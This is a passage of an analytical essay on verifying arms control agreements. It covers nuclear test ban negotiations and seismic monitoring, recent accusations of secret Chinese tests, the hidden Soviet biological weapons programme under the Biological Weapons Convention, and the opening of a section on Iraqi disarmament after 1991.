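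The Western delegation calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify underground explosions of one kiloton, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. They compromised on a less sensitive system, for explosions of five kilotons or more, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Of these posts, 15 to 20 would be on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff. The network would identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton events, but would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be bombs.

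Those would require a visit by inspectors. Even then, a test would be hard to prove, because a deep explosion traps its debris in a small volume of rock. Inspectors would look for fresh tunnels and abandoned equipment, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive material. Scoville still thought the system would deter secret tests above one kiloton, as long as inspectors could go where they needed to. Without inspectors, he thought the system could not prevent deep tests "of even moderate yields".

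After underground tests in Nevada that autumn, the US Air Force concluded that small earthquakes were more common in the Soviet Union, and harder to distinguish from explosions, than the experts had assumed in their agreement. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that finding small tests reliably could require inspecting about 1,715 events a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

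The American estimate of Soviet earthquakes was far too high. Soviet scientists said so at the time, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. By then the mistake had shaped the negotiations, and many people abroad suspected that Washington had invented the problem to avoid a treaty.

The other objection proved stronger. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in the middle of a large cavity, a method called decoupling, would send much less energy into the surrounding rock. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. But hiding even ten kilotons would take a spherical cavity roughly 125 metres across, with a volume of about a million cubic metres. Several of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone would dig one.

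### Bargaining over inspections

Seismology could not settle every case, so the treaty came to depend on how many times a year foreigners could visit Soviet territory. Burr and Montford's documents give most of the offers, and the last American figure in the table comes from an encyclopedia article, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

| When | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
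| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, later 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections was based on sampling one in five of the roughly 100 unidentified events that officials expected each year above the size they hoped to police. Suppose that five of those 100 events were secret tests and the inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test with 20 inspections, and a 14 percent chance with three. If better instruments cut the unidentified events to 50, ten inspections would give about the same chance as 20 had before. The United States could therefore lower its figure as seismology improved without greatly reducing its chance of inspecting a secret test.

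These figures are only for visiting a test site, and inspectors who reached one might still fail to prove that a test took place. Harold Brown, a scientist on the American delegation, thought in late 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of success. But satellites, spies or a report of heavy digging could point inspectors to the most suspicious places, so three visits might be worth more than 20 random ones.

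The required level of detection also depended on how much a country could gain by cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, believed that a complete ban would favour the United States because its weapons were more advanced, and that the risk was greater without a treaty than with one. The State Department had argued since 1959 that an imperfect system would be enough if it discouraged cheating. In terms of the deterrence formula, they thought the gain from cheating (G) was modest, so the probability of detection (p) could be modest too. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, wanted a system that would catch all cheating.

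The Soviet Union objected mainly to spying. Khrushchev thought a small number of visits would have a "sobering effect" on any government tempted to cheat, but told the British ambassador that demands for more were an attempt to introduce spies. Eisenhower did see inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave a better reason for objecting, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A visit that reassured Washington about testing could therefore also have shown it how few missiles the Soviet Union had, an example of the transparency-security trade-off.

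By early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on the number of inspections looked close. Kennedy had privately authorised a negotiator to settle for five, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. Khrushchev claimed that an American diplomat, Arthur Dean, had already offered two to four, which Dean denied. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented a treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

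### The moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The three governments had meanwhile stopped testing under a moratorium that began on 31 October 1958, with no inspectors or penalties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 1 and 3 November, and Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but did not do so. At the end of 1959 he made the American commitment purely voluntary.

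On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost immediately. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion and asked, "What choice did we have?" In October the United Nations General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it within days. The United States returned to atmospheric testing in April 1962, and the four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests that year.

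Some American officers suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret during the moratorium, but nobody found proof. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium before it would risk being caught, and it did so in 1961. Perfect detection did not save the moratorium because the Soviet Union lost little by leaving, beyond facing some criticism and giving up its rivals' restraint. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that detecting a violation matters only if the consequences leave the violator worse off.

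The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders keener on an agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections. They turned instead to a proposal that the United States had made several times since 1959, which would ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Khrushchev had always rejected it. He changed his mind in the late spring of 1963, and the three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

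The treaty needed no inspectors because each party could check the others with its own aircraft, ships and listening posts. Only tests far out in space might have gone undetected, and the United States launched its first satellites designed to detect them that October. McNamara had pointed out that under such a treaty the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The negotiators could have agreed to a complete ban without inspections, as governments did for biological weapons in 1972, but the US Senate was very unlikely to accept that for nuclear tests.

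The ban on atmospheric tests was a proxy rule that happened to fit the public's main complaint, fallout, very closely. Wind carries radioactive dust far enough to harm people a long way off, and an aircraft with a filter can collect the same dust over international waters as evidence of a test. The rule fit concerns about the arms race less well, because a bomb design that succeeds in a tunnel is as dangerous as one that succeeds in the air.

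One clause of the Limited Test Ban Treaty also applied to underground tests. It forbids any explosion that causes radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes it. Underground tests sometimes leaked, and an American one in Nevada in December 1970 sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high. American officials noticed Soviet leaks too. Each government could detect the other's violations but didn't want to discuss its own, so they had what National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) calls a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other in public.

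### Less fallout and more tests

The treaty worked well against fallout because its parties included the two countries that had produced the most. The three parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the average person's yearly dose from fallout fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China did not sign, and the treaty could not stop them from testing. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China held 23 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

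The number of tests went up.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 |

The average number of nuclear tests rose from about 32 a year before 1964 to about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, the year of the last American test. All the tests from 1964 on were underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had agreed to support the treaty only if the government continued its own testing programme, so part of the increase resulted from what was agreed to get the treaty ratified. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

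Campaigners had reason to think that the treaty had placated them with a partial concession. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64 percent of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 percent did in 1964. The movement shrank while the weapons laboratories were busier than ever, and governments did not agree on a complete ban for another 33 years. The treaty looks very much like an example of what Edelman called symbolic reassurance.

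However, Edelman was describing laws that change little, and the 1963 treaty removed a poison from children's milk. Other events, such as the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis and the start of the Vietnam War, also drew attention away from testing. The campaign probably could not have won a complete ban then by holding out, given the Soviet and Senate positions on inspections. Holding out would more likely have led to no treaty and several more years of fallout.

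The treaty therefore succeeded as a public health measure but did not slow the arms race. Its preamble presented it as a step towards ending all tests, but once the fallout stopped, the public had much less reason to insist on a full ban. The campaign had linked slowing the arms race, a goal remote from most people's daily lives, to ending the fallout that worried parents, and governments could stop the fallout without slowing the arms race.

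### The 1996 treaty and its monitoring network

After the Cold War, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The disarmament conference in Geneva failed to reach the required unanimity, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons.

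Most countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced the 179th ratification in July 2026. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

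By early 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had certified 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its worldwide monitoring network, which records seismic waves, sound in the ocean, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told diplomats that the network could detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the size the Geneva experts designed their network to detect (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

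The number of tests fell sharply as well. Floyd counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen announced weapons tests since, the last in 2017. He probably gives verification too much credit for the change, since the large powers had already stopped testing or were about to, and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations. But good monitoring does explain why no government has managed a large test in secret and why rivals could risk stopping at the same time.

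On-site inspection is still missing because the treaty allows it only once it is in force. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. For now they can only practise, and in the autumn of 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, Floyd said in an interview (Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)). Some played the inspectors and others the country under suspicion.

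### Accusations of secret tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, gave details in a speech on 6 February 2026 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He repeated an older American finding that Russia had conducted tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. He also made a new and more specific accusation that China had exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, used decoupling to hide it, and prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

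The CTBTO responded the same day, saying its network had detected nothing on the date in question "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The network cannot rule out a very small test, so this did not clear China. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data were not enough to determine their cause.

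American officials were more confident. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. He relied on a magnitude 2.75 reading from a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). He would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

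The most useful independent opinion comes from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests. It found that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as an explosion's usually are. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also found nothing conclusive either way in satellite pictures of the test site.

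This evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't prove that it was nuclear. Even if there was an explosion, it might have been chemical, since conventional explosives produce nearly the same seismic waves. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, noted in *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. IPPNW had stated a month earlier that all signatories are complying, but that claim is no better supported than the American charge, because nobody can verify compliance for explosions this small.

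A detection method's enforcement breaking point is the size of violation below which it stops working. For the whole network this is about 500 tonnes, but it varies from place to place. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites research suggesting that the network may detect explosions of a few tens of tons or less at known test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. However, identifying an event is harder than detecting it, and in the 2020 case identification failed.

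A country can hide a larger test by decoupling it, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and Liang reports an estimate of 20 to 40 for hard rock like that at China's test site. NORSAR's head of seismology thought the 2020 signal would match an ordinary nuclear explosion of tens of tons. If the figure was 20 tons, a decoupled explosion of 400 to 800 tons could have produced the same signal. By 1959 estimates, an 800-ton explosion would need a cavity more than 50 metres across, and digging it would leave about 200,000 tonnes of rock to dispose of. Hiding that work from satellites would be hard, but not impossible, at a site where digging is routine.

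On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

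How much this gap matters depends on what a country can learn from very small tests. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help to improve more advanced designs. The most valuable tests are therefore mostly too big to hide, which is what a well-designed ban should achieve. Chinese designers would probably learn more from each new test than American designers would, because China has carried out only 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000.

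For the same reason, the United States would lose more than it gained by answering a suspected Chinese test with its own if China then tested openly. China's foreign ministry says Washington invented the charge as a pretext for American tests. Whether or not that is true, the danger remains that a government that cannot rule out small tests by its rival has an argument for starting its own, even if the rival is innocent.

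Inspectors might once have settled the question, but one inspection could not have covered both events. The CTBTO's estimated positions for them are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and the treaty limits a search area to 50 kilometres in any direction. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months, so to find proof now, they would probably have to drill into the right piece of rock.

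Even without bringing the treaty into force, the nuclear powers could let each other observe their test sites. The United States explodes small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows this, but from a distance it looks much like the work the United States suspects China of doing. The Arms Control Association wants voluntary measures at these sites, which campaigners first proposed in 2005. In September 2026 the Trump administration was holding confidential talks with China about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

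An instrument close enough to show that no chain reaction occurred may also reveal how a weapon works, the same difficulty Khrushchev described. To avoid this, both sides could agree to use a simple radiation detector that reports only whether the neutron count exceeded a set level. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

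## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use organisms such as bacteria and viruses to spread disease. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the laboratories and factories to other work. No treaty required this. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) calls the decision highly unusual and unanticipated.

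Public anger played a part, although most of it concerned other weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and campaigners opposed the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Officials also thought the United States was giving up very little. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear ones.

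Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with biological and chemical weapons together, as earlier negotiators had always done. It dropped this demand in 1971 and settled the final wording with the United States. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining and transferring biological weapons.

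### What the negotiators left out

The American and Soviet negotiators deleted two parts of the British draft that Leitenberg considers essential: a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. Even the British draft provided for inspections mainly to investigate complaints of biological attacks, and did not include routine laboratory inspections. Under the final text, a country that suspects a violation can consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

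A ban on research would have been hard to apply, because the same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention's ban depends on purpose instead. A country may keep dangerous organisms only for protective or other peaceful purposes, and only in types and quantities that suit those purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) notes that the criterion keeps the ban relevant however science develops, because it covers organisms that nobody has discovered yet.

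The drawback is that an inspector who finds a tank of bacteria still has to work out what the owner plans to do with it. Sanders' 20-megawatt limit for data centres avoids that problem but would become outdated as chips improved.

The United States had several reasons to accept a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors over nuclear tests for years and would probably have done so again. Even wide access might not have shown whether a country was complying, since weapons work could go on in any large vaccine plant. And the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so the treaty required almost nothing more of it and might restrain other countries.

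American officials thought the gain from cheating (G in the deterrence formula) was so small that a low probability of detection (p) hardly mattered. They were judging by the weapons of the 1960s. But scientists developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s, as the treaty was being signed, and this technology raised the gain a government might expect.

### Biopreparat and the standby plants

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, within weeks of the UN General Assembly endorsing the text of the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the decision between 1969 and 1971. Russia has never opened the records, so historians rely heavily on what former employees remember.

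A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation but reported to a directorate of the army's General Staff. The disguise was convincing because Biopreparat's buildings and equipment fitted in with the Soviet Union's large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. A second edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so scientists could also point to real civilian projects.

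The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The facilities included at least seven or eight standby plants, which the government kept ready for a major war. An inspector visiting one in peacetime might have found no weapons, but together the plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

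Estimates of the staff are rougher. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the number at about 30,000 at Biopreparat and 60,000 in the whole programme. These totals include guards, maintenance workers and people who did ordinary medical research, so the number who knowingly worked on weapons must have been much smaller. Even so, FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, calls the programme by far the largest of its kind that any nation has undertaken.

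### How the ban added to the secrecy

The Soviet Union kept all its weapons programmes secret, but it classified its biological weapons programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons. Zilinskas attributes this to the treaty, which was about to make biological weapons illegal while nuclear weapons remained legal. Officials needed a special clearance to know about the programme, and between 1969 and 1971 very few civilians or officers had one. In the early 1990s researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy and published the results in two volumes, neither of which contains the word "biological".

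Political control of the armed forces was already weak. Brezhnev left military decisions to the defence ministry, and one general recalled Brezhnev trembling when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a legal programme, however, a rival general can still object that the weapons do not work, an economist can ask what else the money would buy, and a diplomat can warn of the consequences of discovery. Few such people knew about Biopreparat's real work, so few could object to it. Leitenberg says the programme was kept going by a small group of senior scientists, the directorate in charge of it, and senior officials of the commission that oversaw military industry.

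In the late 1960s, before the treaty, one faction in the defence ministry thought the programme was producing nothing useful and that growing Soviet nuclear forces made it unnecessary. The American renunciation may have strengthened their case, since Washington had decided that biological weapons had little military use. They lost the argument, and the new level of secrecy made it difficult to reopen.

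Some of this secrecy was older than the treaty. In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov declared that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. The Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion, although the agreement then in force banned only the use of such weapons. Before 1972, however, a Soviet leader could still have revealed the programme to deter an enemy. Afterwards, revealing it would have meant admitting a breach of the treaty. The weapons were then useful only as a surprise, which was another reason for secrecy.

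Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but they had no right to visit the site, and several respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. FAS describes American intelligence about the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value.

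The same secrecy later obstructed Mikhail Gorbachev. By 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was discussing the programme under the heading "Special Problems". Its members considered destroying the stockpile and keeping everything else, but the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but he was trying to control it with information from the people who ran it.

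### Did suspicion of the United States cause the expansion?

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union expanded its programme in case the United States had a secret one. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them.

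In August 1972 four Soviet officials under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The visit cannot have caused the expansion of the Soviet programme, which the Central Committee had approved months earlier. But it shows that a friendly tour can achieve little, because an empty laboratory may mean that a programme has ended or that it has moved. Soviet officials claimed that the Americans had moved theirs to universities and private companies, which no visit to the old sites could disprove.

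From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

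Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to expand the programme, even though the false reports reached Moscow while leaders were considering the expansion. His main reasons are that Central Committee papers on the programme never mention the deception, and that none of the officials and senior scientists he interviewed led him to think it had mattered. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme.

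The papers are weak evidence, since they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, because a former official who had helped to break the treaty would have had good reason to blame an American trick. But few of the people who made the decision were still available, and Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas, published two years earlier, was more cautious. The evidence supports little more than FAS's summary of that book, which says the deception "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet officials already held.

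Zilinskas puts more weight on ambition. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with party connections, wanted money to catch up. He became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed modern biotechnology for weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, and the defector who described the letter had never read it. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom the two historians interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the expansion.

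Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the army and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the biological weapons programme and wanted to save it from its critics. The Soviet armed forces habitually copied any new American military technology. They also tended to misread American publications. When a US Army journal printed a speculative article in 1970 about future biological weapons, Soviet officers probably took it for official policy, because a similar article in a Soviet journal would have had official approval.

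Many of the programme's former scientists said that China was the intended target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and according to one general, the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet military could have delivered biological weapons to the United States, apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets. Being unable to reach most of the United States would be strange for a programme meant as a response to a secret American one, although the weapons could still have reached American troops in Europe.

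The staff therefore really did suspect the United States, and their suspicion was useful to people who wanted the programme for other reasons. Ovchinnikov could get money for biology by warning that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons, and Smirnov could answer his critics by saying that Nixon had lied. We do not know whether the men who made the final decision believed these claims. Zilinskas infers that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth.

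Suspicion that the United States was cheating was probably not enough by itself to make the Soviet Union violate the convention. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when the United States had no biological weapons programme. The United States also suspected the Soviet Union, and by the early 1980s was openly accusing it of violations. In response, the United States spent more on defences against disease but did not go back to making biological weapons.

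Better access could still have removed one of the programme's justifications. Alibek said he had believed in the American programme until December 1991, when he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw they were out of use. His superiors wanted a report with the opposite conclusion, and he soon resigned. Inspections could therefore persuade people who sincerely believed in the threat, but not officials whose jobs depended on it.

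### A defector, private protests and an admission

The West learned the scale of the programme from a defector rather than from monitoring instruments. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates this to late October and Zilinskas to March, but October is the usual date.) In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. From May 1990 to July 1991 they raised it up to 15 times, including with Gorbachev, who denied that it existed.

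Western leaders kept these protests private because they were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and nuclear missiles and did not want to weaken him. The loss (L) to the Soviet Union from being caught was therefore small. If the programme was worth 10 to the Soviet leadership and the loss from exposure was 1, the probability of detection would have had to be 10/11, or about 91 percent, to deter it. In fact, even certain detection would not have been enough, since the Soviet Union kept its facilities after the defection. Inspectors would have helped the West find the programme earlier, but this evidence suggests that detection alone would not have stopped it.

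In January 1991 Soviet officials let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts gave innocent explanations and restricted what the visitors could see, but the experts left convinced that the programme was offensive. Pasechnik had helped them greatly by telling them where to go and what to look for. Experienced people can evidently recognise a very large weapons programme behind a civilian front, at least with such help.

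In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted under American pressure that there had been an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but they stayed in their posts. More defectors came forward, and in September the Americans and British said that the work was still going on. That month Russia agreed in a joint statement with them to open its military biological sites.

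Russian negotiators drew out the talks on how the visits would work until the three governments gave up in 1996. By Leitenberg's account, Yeltsin had lost interest long before, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Three defence ministry laboratories remain closed to foreigners. After Vladimir Putin took over, Russia withdrew its admission of an offensive programme and has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

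Aid money gained foreigners more access to the programme's sites than protests did. American and European aid programmes paid to convert the sites that had belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, which allowed foreigners to visit and see that the work there was now civilian. The military laboratories did not take part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme has ended completely.

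### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet case gave other governments a strong reason to add inspections to the convention. From 1995 they negotiated a supplementary protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and admit investigators after a serious accusation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

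American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator and that visitors could discover commercial secrets or weaknesses in the country's defences against biological attack. The second objection reflected the transparency-security trade-off, and the United States now held the position Khrushchev had taken over nuclear tests. That position became more awkward that September, when the *New York Times* revealed secret American research projects. The government called them defensive, but other countries could have seen some of them as violations.

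The first objection holds for a small programme, which might fit into a single undeclared building, but it is less convincing for one the size of the Soviet programme. Moscow would have had to declare dozens of suspicious sites and prepare a cover story for each, or leave them out and risk that a defector or a satellite photograph would expose the omission. Either choice would have made cheating harder. The protocol might have deterred the kind of violation that had happened, even if it could not rule out others.

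Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification is impossible, because the equipment and methods for making medicines can also serve a weapons programme. If "true" verification means proof that a country has no weapons work anywhere, they are probably correct. Governments accepted a lower standard for the ban on nuclear tests, knowing that very small explosions might escape detection. That standard is harder to accept for biological weapons, because a small violation may be worth almost as much to the violator as a large one.

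### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The United States remained wary of verification talks for more than two decades. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel accepted that AI could not solve the problem alone, but urged diplomats to use the unexpected US interest before it faded.

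The administration published no plan. On 15 December, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a researcher who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno discussed how AI could help governments fill in forms, monitor supply chains and flag risky research. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his talk and did not connect it with AI.

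Formal negotiations have gone slowly. In 2022 governments set up a working group to strengthen the convention and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It did not finish at its December session. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, which closed after one day.

By February 2026 governments generally agreed that a conference in 2027 should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what the group should consider. Some thought that only legally binding measures could work, while others wanted to look at voluntary ones too. The United States proposed that verification cover only the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many countries wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the treaty's promise of help with peaceful biology so that they could complain when richer countries refused to export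 equipment to them.

The August session settled nearly all the remaining wording on what the new group might discuss, although the United States again raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". By the end, negotiators had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the whole report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, so agreement is further off than that figure suggests. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists export controls among the issues still in dispute.

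The working group decides by consensus, so any government can block an agreement, including one with something to hide. Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections to the overall package. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). If the group succeeds and the 2027 conference approves the result, governments will begin discussing how to verify compliance with the convention, but they will not yet have agreed to any inspections.

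## Iraq after 1991, a disarmed state that could not prove it

The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspectors. Inspectors worked in Iraq for more than seven years, and the country gave up nearly all its banned weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN body, UNSCOM, would supervise the work, except for the nuclear part, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle. As the Arms Control Association explains, the resolution put the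 burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to declare all its banned weapons and programmes, the inspectors had to check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift the economic sanctions.

### Weapons destroyed without a record

The fullest account of what Iraq did next comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The team relied heavily on captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution, and checked their answers against documents where it could.

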